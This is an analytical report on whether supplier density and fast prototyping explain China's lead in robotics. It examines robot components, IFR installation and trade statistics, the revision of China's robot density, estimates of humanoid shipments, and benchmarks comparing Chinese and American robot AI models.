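# Whether industrial scale and fast prototyping explain China's position in robotics and AI hardware

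## Robots, their parts and the argument about speed

Robotics is the engineering of machines that do physical work under the control of a program. China is the largest market for such machines. Its factories installed more industrial robots over five years than factories in all other countries combined, according to *Embodied AI*, a 2026 report by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. Many engineers and investors say China's position comes from having suppliers near robot makers, which lets the makers build a machine, break it and build the next version sooner than American competitors. Others say Chinese factories make so many robots and parts that each one costs less. Both explanations depend on what a robot contains, how many firms are needed to supply its parts and how hard each part is to make.

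### The machines

An industrial robot is usually an arm with up to seven joints that repeats one task in a factory. A typical task is spot welding two sheets of a car body. The arm presses on programmed points with the same force for the same number of seconds each time, so the sheets must always meet in exactly the same place. If one is slightly out of position, the weld suffers. According to *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*, a 2025 essay by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, more than four million robots are at work worldwide, and about nine in ten of those shipped each year are standard industrial robots. The rest are "cobots", weaker and slower arms with extra sensors that can work beside people. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chongqing car plant that runs over 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles and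 finishes a car every 60 seconds.

Four-legged robots, or quadrupeds, carry cameras and other instruments over ground where wheels would struggle, and are commonly used to inspect construction sites. Humanoids are shaped roughly like people, though they sometimes have a wheeled base instead of legs, because their makers want them to work in places designed for people. A humanoid can have more than 40 separately driven joints, and no standard design has emerged, according to *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (Bezold, Moehlenkamp and colleagues, 2026), a study by the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA and the consultancy P3. A humanoid maker therefore needs several times as many joints per machine as the maker of a robot arm, and often has to redesign them from one version to the next.

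### One joint, part by part

An actuator is the unit that moves a robot's joint. In its electric motor, coils of wire in a fixed ring create a rotating magnetic field, which turns a rotor carrying permanent magnets. The magnets, usually an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron, supply a strong field without drawing current, so a small, light motor can produce useful torque, or turning force. For hips, knees and shoulders, designers often buy the ring and rotor without a housing and build them directly into the limb. This saves weight and space, but the parts must be aligned very precisely.

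Such a motor spins too fast and too weakly to lift a leg. A reducer, a precision gearbox, lowers the speed and raises the torque, or turning force. With a gear ratio of 16, the joint turns 16 times slower than the motor and, friction aside, with 16 times the torque. *X2-N* (2026) describes a humanoid that can both walk and roll. Its knee actuator weighs 990 grams, has a gear ratio of 16 and delivers up to 120 newton-metres, so the motor needs to produce only about 7.5. The elbow actuator weighs 410 grams, has a ratio of 72 and reaches 40 newton-metres from a motor producing less than 0.6.

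Designers of humanoid robots choose mainly among three types of reducer. In a strain-wave reducer, also called a harmonic drive, an oval plug turns inside a thin, flexible toothed cup and presses the cup's teeth against a rigid outer ring at two opposite points. The cup has slightly fewer teeth than the ring. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring 202, each full turn of the plug shifts the cup by only two teeth, a ratio of 100 to 1. The teeth have almost no play between them, so this type suits precise joints, but the cup flexes on every turn and eventually fatigues. A planetary reducer has a central gear that drives several smaller gears around it inside an outer ring. It wastes less energy and carries more load than a strain-wave reducer, but has more play. A cycloidal reducer rolls a lobed disc off-centre inside a ring. It withstands shocks well, but vibrates at high speed and is expensive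 to make.

The choice of reducer affects the rest of the joint. *Comparison between External and Internal Single Stage Planetary gearbox actuators* (2025) explains that harmonic drives lose so much energy to friction that a robot needs a separate torque sensor to measure how hard it is pushing. The alternative is a strong motor with a low-ratio planetary gear, typically between 5 to 1 and 15 to 1, which lets the computer estimate force from the motor's current. Engineers first developed this "quasi-direct drive" for the Mini-Cheetah, a four-legged robot from MIT, and many vendors now sell versions of it. *AGILOped* (2025) describes an open-source humanoid whose builders bought ten ready-made units at $545 each. A laboratory anywhere can order such a part from a catalogue, so a nearby supplier should matter most for custom parts.

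Bearings, an encoder and a drive circuit complete the joint. The bearings hold the turning parts in line. The two-armed robot in *AthenaZero* (2026) has a crossed-roller bearing at each motor's output. Its rollers alternate in direction, so a single bearing can resist loads from several sides. The encoder measures the joint's angle. The drive circuit switches current into the motor's coils and continuously corrects it, using separate control loops for position, speed and current. Some joints, such as ankles, use a screw that converts the motor's rotation into a straight push.

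Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, has 28 joint actuators in its body and another 50 in its latest hands, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* (2026). McKinsey attributes 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts to actuators.

### Battery, sensors, hands and computers

Humanoids run on lithium-ion cells originally developed for electric cars. Bezold and colleagues put the running time at two to four hours per charge, long enough for a demonstration but not a factory shift. Depth cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, map the surroundings, and an inertial sensor tracks the body's tilt and acceleration so the robot can balance. Force sensors in the wrists or feet and touch sensors in the fingertips detect contact. Touch sensors are the least mature of these because their soft materials wear out and their readings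 drift.

Hands are the most expensive single component. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that experts converge on about 20 degrees of freedom, or independent movements, for human-level dexterity. Such a hand typically contains 16 to 20 motors, each six to eight millimetres across. Prices compared in *MIDAS Hand* (2026) range from about $1,500 for an open-source design with 20 degrees of freedom and no touch sensors to about $50,000 for a commercial hand with 22 degrees of freedom and a full set of touch sensors.

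Small processors called microcontrollers read the sensors and run the fast motor loops, while a larger computer interprets camera images and plans movements. Most humanoid makers buy the larger computer from the American chip company Nvidia, which calls its robot range Jetson. SemiAnalysis describes the G1, a humanoid from the Hangzhou company Unitree, as having no American components and using a processor from the Chinese firm Rockchip. But MERICS lists Unitree among the first recipients of Nvidia's Jetson Thor module, so the company as a whole is not independent of American components.

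A robot's computer is a small part of AI hardware. The term also covers AI accelerators, the chips that train or run AI models in data centres, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend, and their fast memory. It also includes the servers and circuit boards that hold, power and connect those chips, and consumer devices that run AI, such as phones and smart glasses. Jetson modules compute quickly but, as MERICS notes, they have relatively low memory bandwidth and cannot link to other chips. Training large models requires high memory bandwidth and linked chips. Engineers can also revise some kinds of AI hardware faster than others. Xu Jincheng, head of the touch-sensor firm Paxini, says a round of circuit-board revision takes one to two weeks, according to the Chinese government's Belt and Road Portal. Correcting a fault in a chip design that has already gone to the factory can take months.

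### The argument and its links

SemiAnalysis makes the bluntest case for speed. The firm argues that engineers have to rebuild a robot many times to get it working, removing small faults at each attempt, and that companies with affordable factories nearby can make more attempts. Its main example is the drone maker DJI, which could get parts from Shenzhen factories within hours, while its American competitor GoPro took weeks over each version. Reyk Knuhtsen, the firm's robotics lead, returned to the theme in ChinaTalk's interview *The Robots Are Here*, which treats iteration speed as more important than demonstrations of dancing robots.

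Casado and Neuberger (2025), in *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race*, put more weight on which kinds of firms are located near each other. They argue that when toolmakers, assemblers and customers share a city, firms find new uses for parts, rearrange production around them and accumulate know-how that outsiders cannot see. They accept that subsidies have helped but think a focus on them "misses the biggest part of the story". Both write for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and their essay ends with a call for lighter American regulation, which would suit a technology investor.

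Chinese state media give much the same account. *Inside China's robot valley* (2026), a Xinhua article published in The Independent (Uganda), describes a ten-kilometre avenue in Shenzhen where firms benefit from the "speed of proximity". In the article, a public relations manager at Mammotion, which makes robotic lawnmowers, says that about 70 percent of manufacturing can be done on the avenue and up to 90 percent within Shenzhen. These are the company's own estimates, for a machine much simpler than a humanoid.

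Taken apart, the argument has five links:

1. Many specialised suppliers sit close to the robot makers and to one another (a dense supply chain).
2. Because they are close, parts arrive sooner.
3. Because parts arrive sooner, the build cycle shortens. A build cycle is one round of designing, getting parts, assembling, testing and learning what failed.
4. More cycles in the same time produce a better or cheaper machine.
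5. That machine wins the market.

Evidence for one step in the argument about speed does not establish the next. Casado and Neuberger say that Chinese firms can source nearly a whole robot within a cluster such as Shenzhen, yet MERICS reports that one German and two Japanese companies supply 90 percent of the special ball screws that robots need for precise positioning. Early delivery shortens the build cycle only if engineers would otherwise be waiting for parts. If the slow step is testing how the robot walks or collecting training data, a nearby supplier makes little difference.

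A company can also develop products faster by making its own parts. Estun, a Chinese maker of industrial robots, produces up to 95 percent of its core components itself, and SemiAnalysis credits this for its rapid product development. McKinsey likewise says that humanoid makers that build their own actuators iterate faster. These companies depend less on nearby suppliers, so their speed is weak evidence that a dense supply chain makes development faster.

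Production is a limited test of success in the market because it can run ahead of sales. Fortune (2026) reported that Matrix Robotics, a Shanghai startup that charges about $99,000 for a humanoid, said it could deliver 5,000 within the year when it had roughly 1,000 orders and had built only a few hundred machines. A better test, proposed by Pangoal Institution researcher Jiang Han in TechNode's *China's humanoid robot boom* (2026), is whether customers order again and how soon a robot pays for itself.

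### Scale, speed and the rival explanations

Scale here means how many units a company makes, and speed means how often it can try a change. Leaderdrive, a Chinese company, is an example of scale. It produced over 100,000 strain-wave reducers in its first 14 years, according to SemiAnalysis. A factory that makes one design in such numbers spreads the cost of its machines over more units, and its workers learn to waste less, even if the design stays the same. EngineAI, a humanoid robot maker in Shenzhen, is closer to an example of speed. Its co-founder Yao Aiwen told China Daily that the company can improve a component in two hours, with some suppliers in the same building. A company could do that even if it made only ten robots a year and each was expensive.

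Advocates often don't separate speed from scale. SemiAnalysis offers Leaderdrive as an example of "rapid iteration", but its figures for units made and market share don't show how often the company changed its design. The market share is also doubtful. SemiAnalysis credits Leaderdrive with 90 percent of the Chinese market for these reducers, whereas Casado and Neuberger, who call the same company Green Harmonic, say more than 30 percent. In China Daily's *China's humanoid robots take the lead* (2026), the investor Andrew Young credits speed and scale together, citing a manufacturing base that lets companies develop products quickly and cut costs as production grows. A low price doesn't distinguish the two either. Unitree's $5,900 humanoid could be cheap because its parts are made in large numbers, or because engineers simplified it over many versions. Separating the two effects would require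 figures for cost at different volumes and a record of how often the design changed.

Four other explanations compete with industrial scale and fast prototyping. The first is state support. Jeff Burnstein, president of the American trade body A3, says China leads because it has had a national strategy for more than a decade, according to Zhang (2026), *China leading in global robotics race, but opportunities for China-US cooperation exist*, in the state-run Global Times. The second is home demand, which may matter as much, since China's huge manufacturing sector gives robot makers customers and places to test their machines. The third is that skills and parts carry over from other industries. MERICS stresses electric cars, and The Next Web's *The factory that built your iPhone is now building the robot* reports that phone suppliers now make actuators and sensors for robots. The fourth is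 China's large pool of engineers, who could design good robots quickly even if their suppliers were far away.

These causes are hard to separate because they occur in the same places. Tech Buzz China's *China's humanoid robots aren't ready*, written after visits to robot companies in China, attributes the country's advantage to a "closed loop" of capital, factories, data, suppliers, customers and local governments. A Shenzhen startup may have all six within a few kilometres, so its success alone doesn't show which of them it needed.

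## How many robots China makes and installs

Most of the numbers in this debate come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body that represents robot makers and national robot associations. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026) reports that China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, a fifth more than in 2024. US factories installed almost 38,500, which moved the US into second place ahead of Japan, where installations fell 19 percent to 36,219. Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026) gives a worldwide total of 603,000, so China accounted for 59 percent.

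Installation figures measure demand. A Japanese-branded arm installed in a Chinese car plant counts toward China's total just as a Chinese-branded one does. Judging China as a maker of robots also requires data on suppliers' market shares, output and trade.

### Who supplies Chinese factories

Chinese brands sold 195,000 of the robots installed in China in 2025, or 55 percent. Their share was 30 percent in 2020, according to the trade publication Industrial Production Worldwide, and first passed half in 2024, when it reached 57 percent. It fell in 2025 because foreign suppliers' sales grew by 27 percent and Chinese suppliers' by 15 percent. Foreign brands sold about 159,000 robots in China that year, four times as many as American factories installed from all suppliers.

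The Chinese share varies widely between industries. IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) breaks the share down by industry for 2024, and Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) gives 2025 installations for the three largest customer industries. The 2025 figures for food and textiles below follow from the falls of 37 and 92 percent that Popa reports.

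| Industry | Installed in 2024 | Installed in 2025 | Chinese suppliers' share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 83,000 | 96,400 | 59% |
| Cars | 57,200 | 78,900 | 31% |
| Metal and machinery | 54,600 | 78,700 | 90% |
| Food and drink | 8,900 | about 5,600 | 80% |
| Textiles, leather and clothing | 5,700 | about 460 | 100% |

Grant-Chapman and colleagues point out that Chinese firms face established Japanese and European competitors in industries that automated long ago, such as cars, but almost none in newer markets such as food and textiles. They take this as an early sign that Chinese firms may be out-innovating their rivals in new markets. The 2025 figures weaken that reading because demand in these small markets fell. Food and textile factories together bought 14,600 robots in 2024, about 5 percent of the Chinese total, and roughly 6,000 in 2025.

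Car makers' record year explains little of the drop in the overall Chinese share. They buy mostly foreign robots, but metal and machinery companies, which buy nine in ten of their robots from Chinese brands, increased their purchases even faster. If Chinese suppliers had kept their 2024 share in every industry, their overall share would have fallen by less than a percentage point, to between 56 and 57 percent. Foreign brands must therefore have gained share within some industries. China Daily's *Chinese factories embrace robot-driven production* (2026) links their growth to demand for high-end robots.

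The China Daily article also misleadingly calls the foreign brands' robots "imported". IFR sorts robots by supplier, and Grant-Chapman and colleagues note that foreign robot companies have long manufactured in China. A foreign company with a factory near Shanghai or Shenzhen can buy from the same nearby suppliers as a Chinese one, so market share by nationality is a poor test of whether a dense supply chain helps.

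### Output and trade

Chinese production statistics are much larger than IFR's installation figures and harder to interpret. *China's Industrial Robot Installations Rose 5% Last Year Amid Global Decline* (Liu, 2025) reports that China produced 556,000 industrial robots in 2024 and Chinese customers bought 302,000, both according to Chinese sources, while IFR's early estimate of installations was 290,000. Sales and installations nearly agree, but production is almost double either figure. Exports are too small to explain the difference. China exported around 70,000 industrial robots in the first five months of 2026, or about 170,000 a year, according to Global Times' *China’s robot exports near 20 billion yuan in Jan-May* (2026), and exports had grown quickly since 2024. Unsold stock or a looser definition of an industrial robot probably accounts for much of the rest. Comparing Chinese production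 with another country's IFR installations therefore overstates China's lead.

Japan is the producer most comparable to China. It exported 117,000 industrial robots in 2024, or 73 percent of its production, according to IFR figures cited in *出口商品技术指南* (2026), an export guide from China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM). This implies that Japan made about 160,000. Chinese brands sold almost 170,000 in China alone that year, so they have caught up with Japan in the number of robots.

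Grant-Chapman and colleagues warn that Chinese firms have a reason to exaggerate their robot purchases, because subsidies depend on them, and argue that Chinese robot makers should be judged by how they compete in foreign markets. China's robot trade has only just come into balance. MOFCOM records robot exports of $1.74 billion in 2025, up 52 percent, and a surplus of $60 million, after a deficit of $1.52 billion in 2023. UIBE Digital Economy Lab's *中国工业机器人贸易月度监测报告* (2026), a monthly trade report from a university in Beijing, finds a larger surplus of $248 million for the first eleven months of 2025. Both use customs data, but only MOFCOM includes surgical robots, and imports of these probably account for most of the difference.

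China also buys different robots from the ones it sells. Two-thirds of its industrial robot imports by value came from Japan in those eleven months. Robots that move silicon wafers around chip factories made up 31 percent of imports, or $386 million, while China exported only $46 million of them. Its largest export category was general-purpose industrial robots, and its largest customers were Vietnam, Thailand and India. Some of these sales are to existing customers opening plants abroad. STEP, a Chinese robot maker that sells more than 1,200 units a year overseas, expanded abroad mainly this way, according to Jiemian's *Chinese robot makers push overseas as China becomes net exporter*. Such sales are weaker evidence of competitiveness than winning a foreign customer from a Japanese rival.

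Much of the apparent jump in exports in 2026 comes from a change in customs categories. Global Times reports robot exports of almost 20 billion yuan ($2.98 billion) in the first five months, well above MOFCOM's total for the whole of 2025. Cleaning robots made up more than 70 percent of the 2026 figure, but MOFCOM's 2025 total leaves them out because they had no customs codes of their own until January 2026. Growth in industrial robot exports slowed from 48.7 percent in 2025, according to Jiemian, to 18.6 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Innovation, industrial strength drive surge in China's AI product exports* (2026). The trade surplus has continued, at $98 million for the first quarter, according to UIBE Digital Economy Lab.

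### Robots per worker

Robot density is the number of industrial robots in use for every 10,000 manufacturing employees. It is meant to compare large and small countries fairly, and for several years it seemed to put China ahead of the US. IFR's *China overtakes USA in robot density* (2022) put China's density at 322 for 2021. IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) ranked China third in the world and put its density at 470 for 2023, against 295 for the US. Liu still cited the 470 figure as IFR data in August 2025.

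For 2024, IFR puts China at 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, in 22nd place, and the US at 307, in eighth. IFR attributes the drop in China's figure to "updated labor market data" from China's National Bureau of Statistics, so the change was in the number of workers. China had more than 2 million robots in use, the largest stock in the world, and that stock was still growing.

IFR's press releases do not give the number of workers, but anyone can recover it by dividing the robots in use by the density and multiplying by 10,000:

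- Old figure, for 2023: 1.76 million robots ÷ 470 × 10,000 ≈ 37 million workers
- New figure, for 2024: 2.027 million robots ÷ 166 × 10,000 ≈ 122 million workers

Before the revision, *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, a post by the blogger ameliakmichael, traced the 37 million to a category in China's statistical yearbook called "urban non-private units", which had 35.8 million manufacturing employees in 2023. The category dates from the planned economy and leaves out private and rural companies, which now employ most Chinese manufacturing workers. A 2023 census covering all types of employer found 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed.

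Those two groups add up to 123 million, close to the 122 million behind IFR's new figure, so IFR now appears to count the self-employed too. IFR also says China's density rose 17 percent in 2024, which implies about 142 for 2023. Dividing the 2023 robot stock by 123 million workers gives nearly the same density, 143.

The blogger estimated 167 robots per 10,000 workers, almost the same as IFR's 166, but the match is partly coincidental. The blogger divided the 2023 robot stock by 105 million workers, whereas IFR seems to have divided the larger 2024 stock by a larger workforce. China's density in 2024 would be about 193 if the self-employed were excluded. That is still far below the American figure, so the reports that China had overtaken the US were wrong.

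The revision also lowered IFR's world average for robot density, from 162 for 2023 to 132 for 2024, although the number of robots in use rose. Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International welcomed the better data but said it would force people "to rethink how we see China as a robot power" on some measures (Demaitre, 2026, *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas*).

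The corrected workforce also puts the 2025 installations in a different light. The US had about 12.9 million manufacturing workers in 2023. Dividing each country's new robots by its workers gives:

- China: 354,000 robots ÷ 122 million workers ≈ 2.9 per 1,000 workers
- US: 38,500 robots ÷ 12.9 million workers ≈ 3.0 per 1,000 workers

China and the United States are adding robots at about the same pace relative to their manufacturing workforces, although the workforce figures are a year or two older than the installation figures, and leaving out China's self-employed would raise its rate to 3.4. China installs nine times as many robots because it has about nine times as many manufacturing workers. Fast prototyping or a special Chinese enthusiasm for automation is therefore not needed to explain most of the gap. However, Chinese workers earn less than American ones, which should make robots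 less worth buying in China. Chinese factories may still keep pace because of cheaper robots, subsidies or a different mix of industries.

The mix of industries installing robots differs greatly between China and the United States. IFR counts 13,500 robots installed by the American car industry in 2025 and about 3,000 each in electronics, metal and machinery, and food. Chinese car makers installed about six times as many as American car makers, and Chinese electronics makers installed more than thirty times as many as American electronics makers. Much of the overall gap comes from China's large electronics industry.

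Even if the two countries install robots at the same rate, the US has nearly twice as many per worker because American factories started earlier. Many of their purchases now replace old machines. US density rose by only 12 in 2024, while China's rose by about 24. Jeff Burnstein of A3 told Demaitre that China trails other major countries but is likely to advance quickly at its present pace.

### Counting humanoids

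Humanoids are a tiny part of the robot market, and sources disagree on how many there are. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a Washington think tank that wants a national robotics strategy for the US. Its report *The U.S. Humanoid Robot Industry Is Falling Behind* counts sales by company, and puts 2025 humanoid sales at about 12,868 for the major Chinese firms and 450 for the leading American ones. The Next Web's *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide* cites a range from the bank Morgan Stanley, and China Daily cites two market research firms, International Data Corporation (IDC) and Counterpoint.

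| Estimate for 2025 | What it counts | Humanoids | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | Sales by major Chinese and US firms | about 13,300 | nearly 90% of world sales |
| Morgan Stanley, in The Next Web | Shipments | 13,000 to 16,000 | about 90% |
| Counterpoint, in China Daily | Installations | about 16,000 | over 80% |
| Grant-Chapman and colleagues | Sales | about 16,000 | a majority |
| IDC, in China Daily | Shipments | about 18,000 | not given |

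The highest estimate is over a third above the lowest, partly because the estimates count different events. A robot is produced when it leaves the assembly line, even if it then sits in a warehouse, and shipped when it leaves the company, perhaps on loan or to a distributor. It is sold when someone buys it and installed when it is set up at a customer's site. These totals can differ widely in a young industry with large inventories and many trials. Some estimates may also share a source, since Grant-Chapman and colleagues' sales figure is the same as Counterpoint's installation figure.

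The definition of a humanoid can also change which company ranks first, since some counts may include wheeled robots or small models that others leave out. UBTech, a Shenzhen company, delivered 1,079 humanoids in 2025, about a fifth as many as either Unitree or its Shanghai rival AgiBot. Shenzhen Government Online's *UBTECH Robotics leads global market* (2026) still ranks UBTech first in the world, because it counts only robots more than 160 centimetres tall that can operate autonomously. UBTech's revenue from its humanoids was 820 million yuan, or about 760,000 yuan ($113,000) per robot. One UBTech robot brings in about as much as 19 of Unitree's $5,900 humanoids, so a ranking by revenue can have a different leader from a ranking by units.

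Much of the information behind these sales figures presumably comes from the companies. Grant-Chapman and colleagues warn that robot startups have a motive to inflate their sales because they advertise large orders. The American figures are also rough. ITIF gives about 150 robots each for Figure AI, Agility Robotics and Tesla, while The Next Web puts each company at a few hundred. The main finding holds despite these uncertainties. If the Chinese firms' sales were half of what ITIF reports and the American firms' were double, the Chinese firms would still have sold seven times as many robots.

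China's lead in humanoid robots widened in 2026. Smart Analytics Global, an American market research firm, estimates that companies shipped 19,100 humanoids worldwide in the first half of the year, up from 5,100 in the same period of 2025, according to China Daily. That six-month total is higher than any of the estimates above for all of 2025. Chinese companies shipped over 97 percent of the 19,100, including about 8,400 from AgiBot and 5,900 from Unitree. The earlier shares of 80 or 90 percent come from other firms, so some of the increase may be due to different methods.

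China's industry ministry expects 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026. If that means shipments, companies would have to ship about 81,000 in the second half of the year, more than four times as many as in the first. If it means production, manufacturers could reach the figure without selling every robot.

Shipment counts don't measure how robots are used after delivery. A robot that greets showroom visitors counts the same as one that works a factory shift. Smart Analytics Global says more than 70 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to industrial or commercial uses, but also that hardware is expanding faster than reliability and safety are improving. The counts also combine sales to ordinary customers with sales to state-backed ones such as China Mobile, and profitable sales with those below cost. UBTech's 820 million yuan is revenue, and the company could have spent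 more than that to build and support the robots.

The totals don't show why China makes so many robots. IFR's president, Jane Heffner, credits China's national robotics strategy. ITIF adds subsidies and low prices. He Shaojun, an official at China's commerce ministry, told Xinhua that robot exports grew because of a complete industrial chain, a huge home market and continuous innovation. The totals are consistent with all three explanations. They are also consistent with the argument about fast prototyping, because they don't record how often a company changed its design.

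## What the robots can do and how good their software is

Few of the humanoids shipped so far can do a factory job as well as a person. UBTech's founder says humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans", according to MERICS, which describes most deployments as small trials of one limited task. A slow robot can still be worth paying for. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research institute Epoch AI, points out that a robot can work 20 hours a day. At half a person's pace, that equals ten hours of human work, more than a normal shift. But the robot comes out ahead only if it makes few mistakes and nobody has to stand beside it, and companies rarely publish error rates or how often a person steps in.

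### Factories and warehouses

The most detailed American results come from Figure AI, a California company. Rivière and Denain report that in a one-hour uncut video, its humanoid sorted packages on a conveyor belt at about a quarter of a worker's speed, with a claimed accuracy of 95 percent. In May 2026, Figure streamed its robots sorting packages for 50 hours. Rai (2026) reports in the Bloomberg article *China sends robots into the world to learn how to be human* that the robots handled nearly 60,000 packages without a mistake. That is one every three seconds, which Figure's chief executive says is about human speed.

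The stream came from Figure's own logistics hub, and Chinese developers dismissed the conditions as "too clean". Gan Ruyi of the Shenzhen company X Square Robot objected that packages in a real hub are always different. Gan works for a competitor, but the objection is fair. AgiBot contrasted the stream with its own robots on real production lines, though Rai's article includes no throughput or error figures for those lines.

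The Chinese battery maker CATL makes a more impressive claim, that its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99 percent reliability. The connectors hang from cables that twist and sag, which makes the job harder than moving boxes. Even so, about ten of every 1,000 connections would need redoing.

Robots built for one kind of job have a better record. Rivière and Denain point to Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that stows and picks warehouse items at close to human speed, and Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy boxes apparently faster than people. Roboticists they interviewed put reliability in such warehouses above 99 percent. Stretch costs an estimated $300,000 to $500,000, and an employee has to bring it to each container.

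Tesla, Apptronik and Agility Robotics have also put small numbers of humanoids into factories, but Rai gives no performance figures for them. Elon Musk has indicated that Tesla will deploy Optimus more widely in 2027, according to City News Service's *The Finish Line Is Only a Starting Point for Robotic Deployment*.

### Racing

Chinese humanoids have improved fastest at running. At Beijing's first humanoid half marathon, in 2025, six of 20 teams finished and the winner took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, according to UNB (2026), a Bangladeshi news agency. More than 100 teams entered the April 2026 race, and a robot from the phone maker Honor won it in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the men's world record, at an average of 25 kilometres per hour.

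About 40 percent of the robots found their own way around the course, while people steered the others by remote control. To encourage autonomy, the organisers multiplied the remote-controlled robots' times by 1.2, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. A remote-controlled Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48:19, but its adjusted time was 57:59.

The race tested legs, motors, cooling and balance. An Honor engineer, Du Xiaodi, credited legs about 95 centimetres long and a liquid-cooling system developed largely in-house, according to PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon defeating the human world record* (2026). The threefold improvement in a year fits what we'd expect from fast prototyping. However, the two winners came from different teams, so the times don't show how much one team gained by rebuilding its machine.

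Running also suits current AI methods better than handling objects does. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers now usually train walking and running entirely in simulation. A program tries movements on a simulated robot and earns a reward for meeting a goal, such as keeping to a target speed. Engineers vary the simulated conditions so that the program also works on a real robot. The finished program is small, with under 10 million parameters, the numbers a model learns. According to Tech Buzz China, EngineAI's robot learned a cartwheel from videos with less than ten hours of computing.

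A cartwheel depends mostly on the robot's own body, but to pour coffee a robot must also recognise the cup and predict how the liquid will move. The Economist's *China will struggle to make money from humanoid robots* illustrates the gap between moving well and responding to surroundings with a Unitree robot that reached 12.66 metres per second in August 2026, faster than Usain Bolt, and then ran into a wall.

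### Scripts, remote control and autonomy

A scripted robot repeats movements that engineers prepared in advance. In teleoperation, a person chooses the robot's movements by remote control. An autonomous robot's software chooses its movements based on what its sensors detect. Many robots combine these methods. In the half marathon, for example, a person could steer a robot while its software kept it balanced.

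A robot's success can depend on combining its AI model with routines written by people. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-6-Astra, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI, controlled eight robot platforms. On a two-armed robot with five-fingered hands, the model failed all three attempts to grasp an object. After people wrote grasping routines for it, the model succeeded in all three attempts, which would look fully autonomous on video.

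MERICS warns that humanoids in promotional videos are seldom acting autonomously. Viewers can't easily tell, because a remotely operated or scripted robot can make the same movements as an autonomous one. The operator can stand out of shot, and a script works as long as every object is where the engineers expected it. Moving an object during the demonstration would reveal a script, but not a remote operator.

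Even an autonomous demonstration can mislead. Editing can hide failed attempts or make a slow robot look faster, and the robot may have practised with only one set of objects. Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops AI models for robots, showed a robot unlocking a door. Rivière and Denain noticed that it turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on that lock. The company's robots succeeded about 52 percent of the time across the set of challenges that included the key.

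### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the tray", and outputs robot movements. Google DeepMind introduced the approach with its RT-2 model. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned from large collections of images and text and can already recognise a cup. They then train it on recordings of robots at work.

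In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how they made such recordings. An operator moves one robot arm by hand and an identical arm copies it. The system stores the robot's state and the views from a head camera and two wrist cameras 25 times a second. Four operators recorded 100 demonstrations of each task. During training, a computer gives the model one moment from a recording and adjusts the model's parameters to bring its predicted movements closer to the operator's.

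Once trained, the model receives the current camera images, the robot's joint positions and the instruction. It returns a short sequence of movements, the motor controllers carry them out, and the cycle repeats. According to Frey and colleagues, the planning and scene understanding layers update fewer than 30 times a second, while the motor control layer updates 200 to 1,000 times a second.

A model that learns by imitation can perform badly in situations its training recordings don't cover. Chen and colleagues checked that every recording showed a completed task, so the recordings contain few serious mistakes. If the gripper drifts away from the recorded paths, the model's next movement is likely to be worse. Small changes to the scene can have the same effect. When Chen and colleagues randomised the lighting, clutter and objects in simulated tasks, the score of a leading Chinese model,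 Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, fell from 22 to 1.6 out of 100.

### American and Chinese models on the same robots

Simulated tests can make models look much better than they are. Unitree's UnifoLM-VLA-0 succeeds 98 percent of the time on LIBERO, a widely used simulated test, according to *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026). Scores on real robots are far lower, and the leading country varies by test.

Chen and colleagues tested ten models on 18 real tasks, such as stacking bowls and plugging in a charger. Each model had ten attempts at each task, and three people scored every attempt without knowing which model had made it. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 came first with 23 successes in 180 attempts. Eleven of those came from two tasks, stacking bowls and standing bottles upright.

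*RoboChallenge* (2025) introduced another set of 30 real tabletop tasks. Two papers from Chinese teams, Alibaba's *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) and *StarVLA-α* (2026), report that the teams' own models scored well above π0.5 on these tasks. The table shows success rates, with a dash where these sources give none.

| Model | Country | RoboDojo, 18 tasks | RoboChallenge, all 30 tasks | RoboChallenge, tasks selected by Alibaba | RoboChallenge, 11 tasks on one type of arm |
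|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | US | 12.8% | – | 21.2% | 12.7% |
| Nvidia GR00T | US | 1.7% | – | 7.5% | – |
| InternVLA-A1 | China | 7.2% | – | – | – |
| StarVLA-α | China | 1.7% | – | – | 33.6% |
| DM0 | China | 0% | 37% | 16.2% | – |
| Qwen-RobotManip | China | – | 45% | 40% | – |

StarVLA-α beat π0.5 by more than two to one in its developers' paper, but π0.5 beat it by more than seven to one in RoboDojo. The tasks differ, and all of RoboDojo's need two arms. Developers may also tune their own model more carefully than an outside team would. RoboDojo deserves more weight for that reason, since one academic team trained all the models on the same demonstrations. Its lead authors work mainly at universities in mainland China and Hong Kong, so national bias probably doesn't explain the American model's win. But the team trained each model only once for each type of robot, and a second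 run could change the order.

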